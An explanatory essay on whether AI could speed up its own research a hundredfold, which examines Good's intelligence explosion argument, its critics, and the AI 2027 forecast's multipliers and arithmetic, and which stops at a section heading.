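# Will AI research speed itself up a hundredfold? The intelligence explosion argument and the case against it

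## What a hundredfold speedup of AI research would mean

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human ability. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. It has become a practical question because AI systems now write software well, and much of the work of building one is writing software, running it and studying the results. A system that can do this work can help build its successor, which can then help build the next one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It may accelerate, hold steady or fade.

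The current argument centres on AI 2027, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI agents take over the coding at a leading AI company and later the research itself, and progress goes from about twice the old rate to a hundred times that rate within a few years. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, replied the same year in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He thinks a hundredfold speedup is very unlikely, though he concedes that if one extrapolates the local constraints that govern decisions within laboratories, "the natural conclusion is an explosion".

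Lambert does not list those constraints, but obvious examples are researchers' limited time and chips. Researchers adopt better coding models to save time and more efficient training methods to free up chips. Each such decision brings the next model a little sooner, so the sequence could move towards an intelligence explosion without anyone planning one. People disagree about whether the sequence will continue or whether drawbacks that are barely noticeable in any single decision will eventually slow it down.

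Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion expect years of progress to happen within months. A year of progress at the old pace would take six months at twice that pace and less than four days at a hundred times that pace. At the hundredfold pace, a decade of progress would take about five weeks.

### How a laboratory improves a model

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its billions of numbers until it does better on a huge body of examples. A laboratory can get a better model by using more computing power ("compute"), which in practice means running more chips for longer. It can also gather better data or find better algorithms, the procedures that set the model's structure and the way it learns. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, group algorithms and data together as software. They concentrate on software because a laboratory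 can use an improved algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale. A software intelligence explosion would be one driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

Better algorithms come largely from trial and error. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch of a typical month, several teams share the chips not used by the main training run. Each team does about one small training run a week and tests and debugs its code at a smaller scale between runs. Ideas that work go on to larger tests, and those that pass are used in the main run. While one team writes code or reads its results, another team's experiments use the chips.

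Researchers run the larger tests because an algorithm that helps a small model may not help a big one, and these tests make research expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch gives most of the chips to the main run, so it probably understates how much computing power research uses. The share used for experiments matters a great deal to the argument because an AI that writes code instantly still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

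Compute and algorithms combine into a single quantity, effective compute. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, defines growth in effective compute as the factor by which a team would have to multiply an older model's compute to match a newer model. The definition assumes the team has only the older model's algorithms and about three months to adapt them to a larger supply of chips. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Algorithmic progress is the part of this growth that comes from needing less compute for the same ability.

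METR acknowledges a weakness in the definition. When two models differ greatly in ability, no single test can establish what "the same performance" means, so METR imagined a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value.

### Three measures of speed

When someone claims that AI makes AI research ten times faster, the "ten" may refer to quite different things.

The speedup may refer to labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match their output with it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

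A hundredfold speedup may refer to the research multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it, including the time spent on experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier as N if one week of progress with AI equals N weeks without any AI from after 2024, provided that compute doesn't grow much in either case. The hundredfold speedup in AI 2027 is a research multiplier.

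Or it may be the overall speedup: how many times faster model capabilities improve than they did before, from all causes together.

Faster algorithmic research speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor if compute keeps growing at its old pace. Suppose that in an ordinary year a laboratory triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Effective compute grows ninefold, with the two sources contributing equally. If AI then makes algorithmic progress three times as fast, the laboratory gets three ordinary years of it in one, and its algorithms become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as efficient. Compute still only triples, so effective compute grows by a factor of 27 × 3 = 81, which is two ordinary years of growth (9 × 9). A research multiplier of three therefore gives an overall speedup of two. In general, when compute and algorithms normally contribute equally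 and compute keeps its old pace, a research multiplier of *m* gives an overall speedup of (1 + *m*)/2.

The labour uplift has to be larger still, because researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which research output is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If AI does nothing to increase experiment compute, tripling output takes nine times the labour. Combining both steps gives the following.

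| Labour uplift | Research multiplier | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 50 |

The bottom row shows roughly how large the claim is under one simple formula. AI 2027 arrives at its number differently, and the formula may well fail near the bottom of the table even if it is reasonable near the top.

Real figures shrink in the same way when converted from one measure to the next. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the labour uplift is the square root of eight, about 2.8. Using a formula that gives labour slightly more weight than compute, he then finds that research runs about 1.8 times as fast. He stresses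 that some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling. Under the equal-contributions assumption from the example above, overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast. The figure would be lower still if AI-written code is wordier or less useful than the code people used to write by hand.

Kwa estimates that a doubling needs a labour uplift of about 3.5, and Cotra estimates 4 to 9. They disagree less than it seems, because Kwa's figure is for doubling research output, whereas Cotra's is for doubling capabilities, which takes a research multiplier of perhaps two to three.

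The research multiplier compares a laboratory with the same laboratory as it would be without AI, while the overall speedup compares it with its own past. A laboratory that merely bought chips faster than before would therefore show an overall speedup, even with no help from AI.

### Benchmarks and the capabilities index

Measuring an overall speedup requires a scale for capabilities. Capabilities are usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI finds that a single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, as models approach the maximum score and further progress stops showing. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology*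 explains, a statistical fit gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is then 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rise from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a gentler slope.

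The overall speedup is then the points gained per year now divided by the points gained per year before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents detecting rapid acceleration from automated research as one use of the index. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores do not match the public scores.

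A ratio like "twice as fast" depends partly on how the statisticians drew the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not add as much cleverness as the step from 115 to 130. The ratio also depends on which tasks the index includes. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of capability showed a clear acceleration, but all three rely on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and which laboratories have worked hardest to improve.

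An acceleration on the index also doesn't prove that AI caused it. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The timing suggests a change in training methods more than a feedback loop.

### Automation, speed and acceleration

The dispute between Lambert and the forecasters mixes three questions that can have different answers: whether AI will automate AI research, whether progress will then be faster, and whether it will keep accelerating.

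Automating coding could speed up research much less than it speeds up coding. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who suppose that an AI able to replace the best human coders would speed up coding about a hundredfold, forecast that research would go only about five times as fast, because people would still be waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. Someone who thinks those delays would slow research more could accept the hundredfold coding speedup and still expect less than a fivefold gain in research.

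Faster progress need not keep accelerating. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress and the pace then stays there. After three years, the world would have made six years of progress at the old rate, a large gain but not an explosion. If the pace instead doubles every year, to two, then four, then eight times the old rate, the same three years would bring fourteen years of progress. Which path occurs depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds research up more than the depletion of easy ideas slows it down. Cotra, who thinks rapid compounding is a serious possibility, points out that even maintaining a doubled pace requires a growing labour uplift, since faster research also exhausts the easy ideas faster. She roughly guesses that an uplift of 4 to 9 might be enough to double progress at the start, but that about 10 is necessary after several months at the new pace.

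Lambert expects AI research to get easier and go faster, so he mostly disputes the idea that it will keep accelerating. But he also predicted that there would be no "obvious acceleration", and the evidence of late 2026 goes against that prediction. On Cotra's reading of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. AI research is not yet fully automated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and states that "we are not there yet".

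METR's twofold figure is an overall speedup, while AI 2027's hundredfold figure is a research multiplier, so the gap between them is not simply a factor of fifty. The evidence on whether AI can close that gap includes Good's argument and its modern versions, forecasts, reports from people who train models, mathematical models of the feedback loop, historical data on the resources progress has required, controlled experiments and surveys. Measurements inside laboratories come closest to observing the loop in operation, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

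## I. J. Good's argument and its critics

I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent most of his pages on how an artificial neural network might store and recall meanings. He gave the intelligence explosion a single paragraph, which runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
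2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

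Step 3 needs a little more argument, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplies in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can be no better than the best machine people can design. A machine that is better at design than people are can design a better machine than that, and therefore one better than itself.

Step 4 does not follow from the other three. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley showed why with a parody. Chalmers recounts it in a 2012 reply to his commentators, also called *The Singularity*. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the parody goes, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suggests that this argument fails partly because a teacher who is 10 percent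 better need not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching.

Good's argument works only if each gain in ability yields at least a proportionate gain in the next design, but he never states this premise. He comes closest when he remarks that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, a machine costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He gives no evidence for this claim.

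### Improvement without an explosion

Suppose the first machine improves on its maker by 1 unit of ability, its successor adds 1/2, the next adds 1/4, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds 2 units. If every gain is 1 unit instead, ability eventually passes any given level, and if the gains grow, ability rises by more with each machine. Good's first three steps are true in all three cases.

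Chalmers imagines a 10 percent increase in intelligence that leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point. If every generation instead improves on the last by 10 percent, intelligence is a hundred times higher after 49 generations.

How long each generation takes also matters. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose processors double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are AI systems running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. A halving series therefore caps ability when the gains shrink, but produces an explosion when the waiting times shrink. As Chalmers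 says, physics would stop the process well before infinity. A more practical limit is the time needed to build a chip factory, which doesn't shrink just because the designers think faster.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument with three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. This timetable is far slower than that of AI 2027.

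Good's step 4 is the move from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supplies its missing premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis has to hold only until AI++ is reached, for example over a hundred sufficiently large steps.

Chalmers's argument doesn't strictly require a general quantity called intelligence, because any ability that helps produce more of itself could drive the loop, provided that other abilities people care about rise with it. His example is programming, which is roughly where the loop has started in practice.

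The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because a machine counts as the next step only if it beats its predecessor by a fixed minimum amount. That is correct, but it leaves open whether such machines will keep appearing. Chalmers more or less agrees, since he wrote that the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

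Chalmers qualifies all his conclusions with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples could include war, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or machines not to go ahead. He thinks motivational defeaters, such as that decision, are the most likely.

Chalmers counts a lack of resources as a defeater, which makes his conclusion weaker than it looks. If a laboratory's AI could design a better successor but didn't have enough chips to test its ideas, that shortage would plausibly be a defeater by his definitions. His argument could therefore be sound and the explosion still not happen. He notes himself that most feedback loops in nature peter out because they run short of something such as energy. One could accept everything he says and still agree with Lambert that AI research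 won't accelerate out of control.

### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned the missing premise into a question about quantities: if an AI uses its ability to make minds larger, faster or better designed, how much new ability does it gain? He calls this gain the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

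He explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. While *k* was below 1, the neutron level rose and then flattened each time the team pulled out a control rod a little. Once *k* reached 1.0006, the level kept climbing and doubled every two minutes.

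In the series 1, 1/2, 1/4, *k* is 1/2. For any constant *k* below 1, the loop is too weak to explode, but an initial gain of 1 still grows to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99.

The reactor's neutron level rose slowly because about 0.6 percent of its neutrons were released late, and the chain reaction needed them to continue. Yudkowsky writes that the level would have doubled every tenth of a second if immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication factor, *k*. Experiments and training runs cause similar delays in AI research. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration and says he is not arguing by analogy.

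He sketches three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Many computing problems demand exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so the gains from reinvestment soon dry up.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people reinvested their discoveries, and AI gradually raises the growth rate.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1).** Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. An AI could also redesign its own mind, which people have never been able to do.

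Yudkowsky defends the intelligence explosion argument. His evidence from evolution is suggestive at best, because it concerns how natural selection improved brains, and the effort needed to find better training algorithms may follow a quite different pattern.

### Can the growth last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines will approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence could keep growing fast through several orders of magnitude. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

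Fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad argues that Chalmers has almost no evidence for sustained growth. Chalmers's main example is that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is also weak evidence about intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was but unable to design a computer. The criticism seems right, because the example shows only that design ability can matter enormously at one moment,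 and the proportionality thesis requires much more than that.

Thorstad next argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and even a better angler faces the same depleted pond. He notes that research productivity in chip-making fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

A good reply to the objection that ideas become harder to find is that AI progress can also add researchers. If an improved algorithm halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on whether the workforce grows faster than ideas become harder to find. Thorstad concedes that some formal models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents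 one such model and an estimate that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

Thorstad also allows that falling productivity may not be a great obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. This concession gives the hundredfold forecast little support, because a hundredfold pace held for one year means a century of progress at the old rate.

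His argument about bottlenecks bears most directly on that forecast. If a computer program can do nine-tenths of its work instantly but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole program runs only ten times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to research done in sequence. For a hundredfold speedup, the research must take no more than 1 percent of the original time, including the time spent waiting for experiments.

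MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives the standard answer to the bottleneck objection, that intelligent agents find ways around bottlenecks. The world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. Similarly, researchers who are short of compute can choose smaller experiments.

But MIRI still expects the bottleneck to limit progress. In its reply, it guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster and they still had computers to work with, progress might go only 50 times as fast. The square-root formula that Cotra uses gives about 32. Both numbers are guesses, but MIRI's implies losing 95 percent of the speedup, even though MIRI is a leading source of arguments for the explosion.

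### What counts as proportionate?

Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, makes the same point against Good using only chess. Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line for over thirty years, although both hardware and algorithms were improving exponentially.

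The pattern is real, but the line is straight partly because of how the Elo scale works. At any level of play, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 percent of the time, or odds of about 16 to 9. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so when a rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially.

Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. A premise about "proportionate" gains means little until someone specifies what quantity is increasing. The research multiplier partly avoids this problem because counting weeks doesn't require deciding how many times smarter one machine is than another.

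### Chollet on environments and linear science

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, rejects the argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which MIRI's reply quotes at length. He argues that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and a set of problems to solve, so improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and leaving everything else as it was. He notes that people with very high IQs do not take over the world. He also argues that civilisation has long used books, computers and science to improve its own problem-solving, without an intelligence explosion.

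MIRI answers that the same reasoning would show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, who also depend on their environment. It argues that humans differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds, so we can learn little about machines from the careers of clever people. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players within three days. Even if a mind needs experience, it may not need much or take long to get it.

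These replies defeat the claim that an explosion is impossible, but they are weaker against a more modest version of Chollet's view. A Go program can play millions of games quickly, and the rules determine who won. An AI testing whether a training method works on large models has to train some fairly large models. The environment that limits it is the laboratory's stock of chips, which faster thinking does not increase. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says that it typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

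Chollet also argues that science needs exponentially growing effort to make linear progress. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) illustrates this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of required effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with the same amount of effort available, and pick the discoveries that give the most impact. Averaged over 100 trials, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

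Chollet then imagines an AI that studies AI. Each discovery makes it faster but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling, so its speed does too, and its progress shrinks towards zero as new discoveries lose value.

This is the series 1, 1/2, 1/4 again, and the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The simulation supports that assumption only loosely, because the ratio between successive researchers isn't constant. The second achieves 39 percent of what the first did, and the third achieves 79 percent of what the second did. Chollet acknowledges that he has no data for his distributions. He also grants that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain, which is a large concession for anyone asking about the next few years.

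MIRI broadly agrees that science has recently advanced linearly but blames human bureaucracy, which it says a single unified AI would not have. It asserts this more than it argues for it. A stronger reply starts from Chollet's own statement that his AI could sustain linear progress, or do better, if its computing resources grew exponentially. More efficient software lets the same chips do more work, so an AI that improves its own software might supply some of those resources itself.

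### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that vastly superhuman machine intelligence would arrive around 2045 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2015). They argued that science runs into a "complexity brake", and wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

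According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves thought the necessary software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating an equivalent from scratch. They thought that reaching a detailed understanding by 2045 would require science to speed up massively. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that engineers can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Laboratories have since built systems that write software by training large networks on huge numbers of examples, without simulating the brain or understanding it in detail. Neuroscientists still lack a full account of the brain, so the complexity brake now looks weak as a claim about what AI requires.

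AI progress could still slow because better minds may be harder to design, whatever they are made of. The essayist Gwern quotes a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, which assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Under that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

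Naam's figure is too pessimistic on his own assumptions. It holds if a team can design at best its own equal, but the team in his example has already built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. If we start from that achievement and keep the square law, the AI improves itself at every step, but its intelligence doesn't explode. With the team's intelligence at 1 and the first AI's at 2, the next machines reach about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and the sequence approaches 4 without passing it.

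### Starting from partial automation

Good's machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so progress no longer has to wait for human thinking. Today's argument starts at an earlier stage, when AI systems write a great deal of code but people still decide which experiments are worth running. Good foresaw a similar stage, in which people and machines would do their best work in a close "symbiotic" relationship. He expected it to attract research grants but did not mention an explosion at that stage. Chalmers noted that a self-improvement loop could in principle begin with a system well below human level, though he thought it "not obvious" that such a system could exist.

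The argument is easier to believe if it starts from partial automation, because nobody has to build a superhuman machine before the loop can begin. But the tasks AI can't yet do then become bottlenecks again. Suppose research consists of tasks done one after another, and AI does some of them instantly. Automating 80 percent of the original work makes research five times as fast, 95 percent makes it twenty times as fast, and 99 percent a hundred times. Because most of the speedup comes from the last few tasks, a modest early speedup could come shortly before a large acceleration, or it could stay modest for decades because those tasks resist automation.

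Reasoning alone can't show which of these possibilities is right. Thorstad does not say that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible, Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and Yudkowsky treats the size of the returns as an open problem. AI can improve AI, but how much each round adds to the next, and for how many rounds, depends on facts about algorithms, chips and experiments that can't be deduced from a definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

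## The AI 2027 forecast of a hundredfold speedup

Good did not specify how much each improvement in AI adds to the next, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives figures. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, until its AI far surpasses people, and presents the story as "one of many possible futures". When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

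The takeoff supplement contains the calculation behind the story's final year. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a superhuman coder in March 2027. For each later milestone, they estimate how long people would need to reach it without AI, given a fixed number of researchers and chips, and then how much faster AI would make that work.

| Milestone | Ability | Research multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
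|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaper | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaper | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than any human at AI research | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
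| Superintelligence | Vastly better than any human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

By these median figures, the multiplier passes 100 in about October 2027. In the story's "race" ending, superintelligence arrives that December, four months earlier than in the table.

### How they chose the multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI that a company could run on 5 percent of its compute, with 30 agents for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. They then guess how much this would speed up research if experiments took as long as before. A company could give all its chips to its most promising project, because that team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code (a factor of 1.5 to 3). Teams could run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute on bugs and failed runs (1.2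 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). But copies of one model share the same blind spots, which could reduce the speedup (0.8 to 1). Multiplying their estimates gives 5.8, which they round down to 5.

The same method gives a 417-fold speedup for the superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027 rejects that figure because it "feels too high", and acknowledges that this is also a reason to doubt the fivefold estimate. It prefers two other methods, which give speedups of 26 and 24.

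To get 26, they imagine that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast, so each person has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60 percent of their usual speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40 percent, since research at leading laboratories needs more compute, and extrapolate to 22 percent for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22 percent is about 7. (Their formula gives 26 percent, and so nearly 8, but the error hardly matters.) They multiply by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 because every worker would be as good as the best. They then reduce the result because the workers would all think alike.

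The 24 is based on estimates by five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whom another team asked about a similar scenario in March 2024. They thought overall progress would be 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with an average estimate of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double that average to convert it to a research multiplier, then multiply by the same 2.5.

The agreement between the two methods, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call surprising, is weaker evidence than it looks. Both methods use the factor of 2.5, and their ranges are very wide, from 8 to 139 for one and from 5 to 112 for the other.

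The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as exceeding the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore apply the 3.25 twice, for a factor of roughly 10, which raises 25 to 250. For superintelligence they multiply by another 8.

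The hundredfold figure therefore depends heavily on what eight people said about their colleagues. They may well be right, but nobody knows whether an AI that surpassed the best human by a similar margin would bring an equal gain, or whether another improvement of that size would bring the same gain again.

### How long people would need alone

The four years between superhuman coder and superhuman researcher are an average of several guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, and a 25 percent chance that it only needs new training exercises, which would take people about two years to build. Otherwise, it needs either much more expensive training or a scientific advance, and they allow about five years for either.

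AI 2027 gets the 19 years by assuming diminishing returns, with each equal gain in ability requiring the same percentage increase in total research. Suppose ten years of research at the 2025 rate produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more years produce a superhuman one. Total research has then grown by half, from 10 years to 15. The next milestone requires twice as large a gain in ability, so the total has to grow by half two more times, to 22.5 years and then to about 34, which means 19 more years. If the superhuman researcher had taken ten more years rather than five, the same calculation would give 60 years.

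The AI 2027 forecast gives an 80 percent range of 2.3 to 380 years for the step that takes 19 years in its median case, and 2.4 to a million years for the step after it.

### One step worked through

Suppose getting from the coder to the researcher takes five years of human work, slightly more than the supplement's four. The multiplier starts at 5 and grows by the same percentage with each year's worth of work, until it reaches 25. The first year's worth takes about nine weeks, the fifth takes two and a half, and all five together take half a year.

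In general, if the human-only gap is *G* years and the multiplier climbs from *a* to *b* in this way, the calendar time is

*G* / ln(*b*/*a*) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*).

With the medians from the table, this formula gives 0.30 years for the step from 25 to 250 and 0.16 years for the step from 250 to 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives the same values, so the arithmetic is sound and any dispute must be about the inputs. Here is the step from coder to researcher with less favourable inputs.

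| Human-only gap | Multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 | Multiplier climbs from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 15 years | 1.5 years | 4.9 years |

If the gap is three times as long and the multiplier reaches only 5, a step that would have taken six months takes nearly five years.

For this step the starting multiplier matters more than the final one. Even if the multiplier stayed at 5 throughout, five years of work would take only one year. The later steps depend more on whether the multiplier keeps rising, because people would need about 114 years to get from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence. The multipliers in the supplement reduce that to five or six months. If the multiplier stopped rising at 25, it would take four and a half years, and if it stopped at 5, about 23 years. Someone could therefore accept the first two multipliers and still expect superintelligence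 in the 2030s.

Superintelligence by early 2028 thus requires the multipliers of 250 and 2,000, which have the least evidence behind them. Kokotajlo and Lifland also treat the multipliers as exact in their simulation, which they list as a limitation. Their 80 percent range for superintelligence already runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and allowing for error in the multipliers would presumably widen it.

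If the scenario's gaps and multipliers are about right, more than a century of research fits into about a year. The scenario is useful because a sceptic can see which number to dispute, but its detail is not evidence that the numbers are right. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

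### The earlier forecast in "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument a year earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that algorithms were becoming more efficient by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. Once AI could do AI research, he argued, hundreds of millions of copies could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into one year, a gain of at least 100,000-fold.

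Ten years of progress in one year is a milder forecast than AI 2027's, though it sounds more extreme. It means a research multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain passes in that scenario before it has a superhuman AI researcher.

Aschenbrenner also assumes far more workers, up to 100 million "human-equivalent" researchers according to *Situational Awareness Summarized*. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman researchers are 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed, or about 1.5 million human equivalents. At that figure, Aschenbrenner's workforce is more than 60 times the size of theirs, yet their multiplier of 25 is larger than his. This is partly because each of their agents is as good as the best human researcher, and partly because Aschenbrenner's decade is a minimum. Still, the comparison shows that the size of an AI workforce only loosely determines the speedup, even in two forecasts that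 both end in an intelligence explosion.

### Criticism of the model

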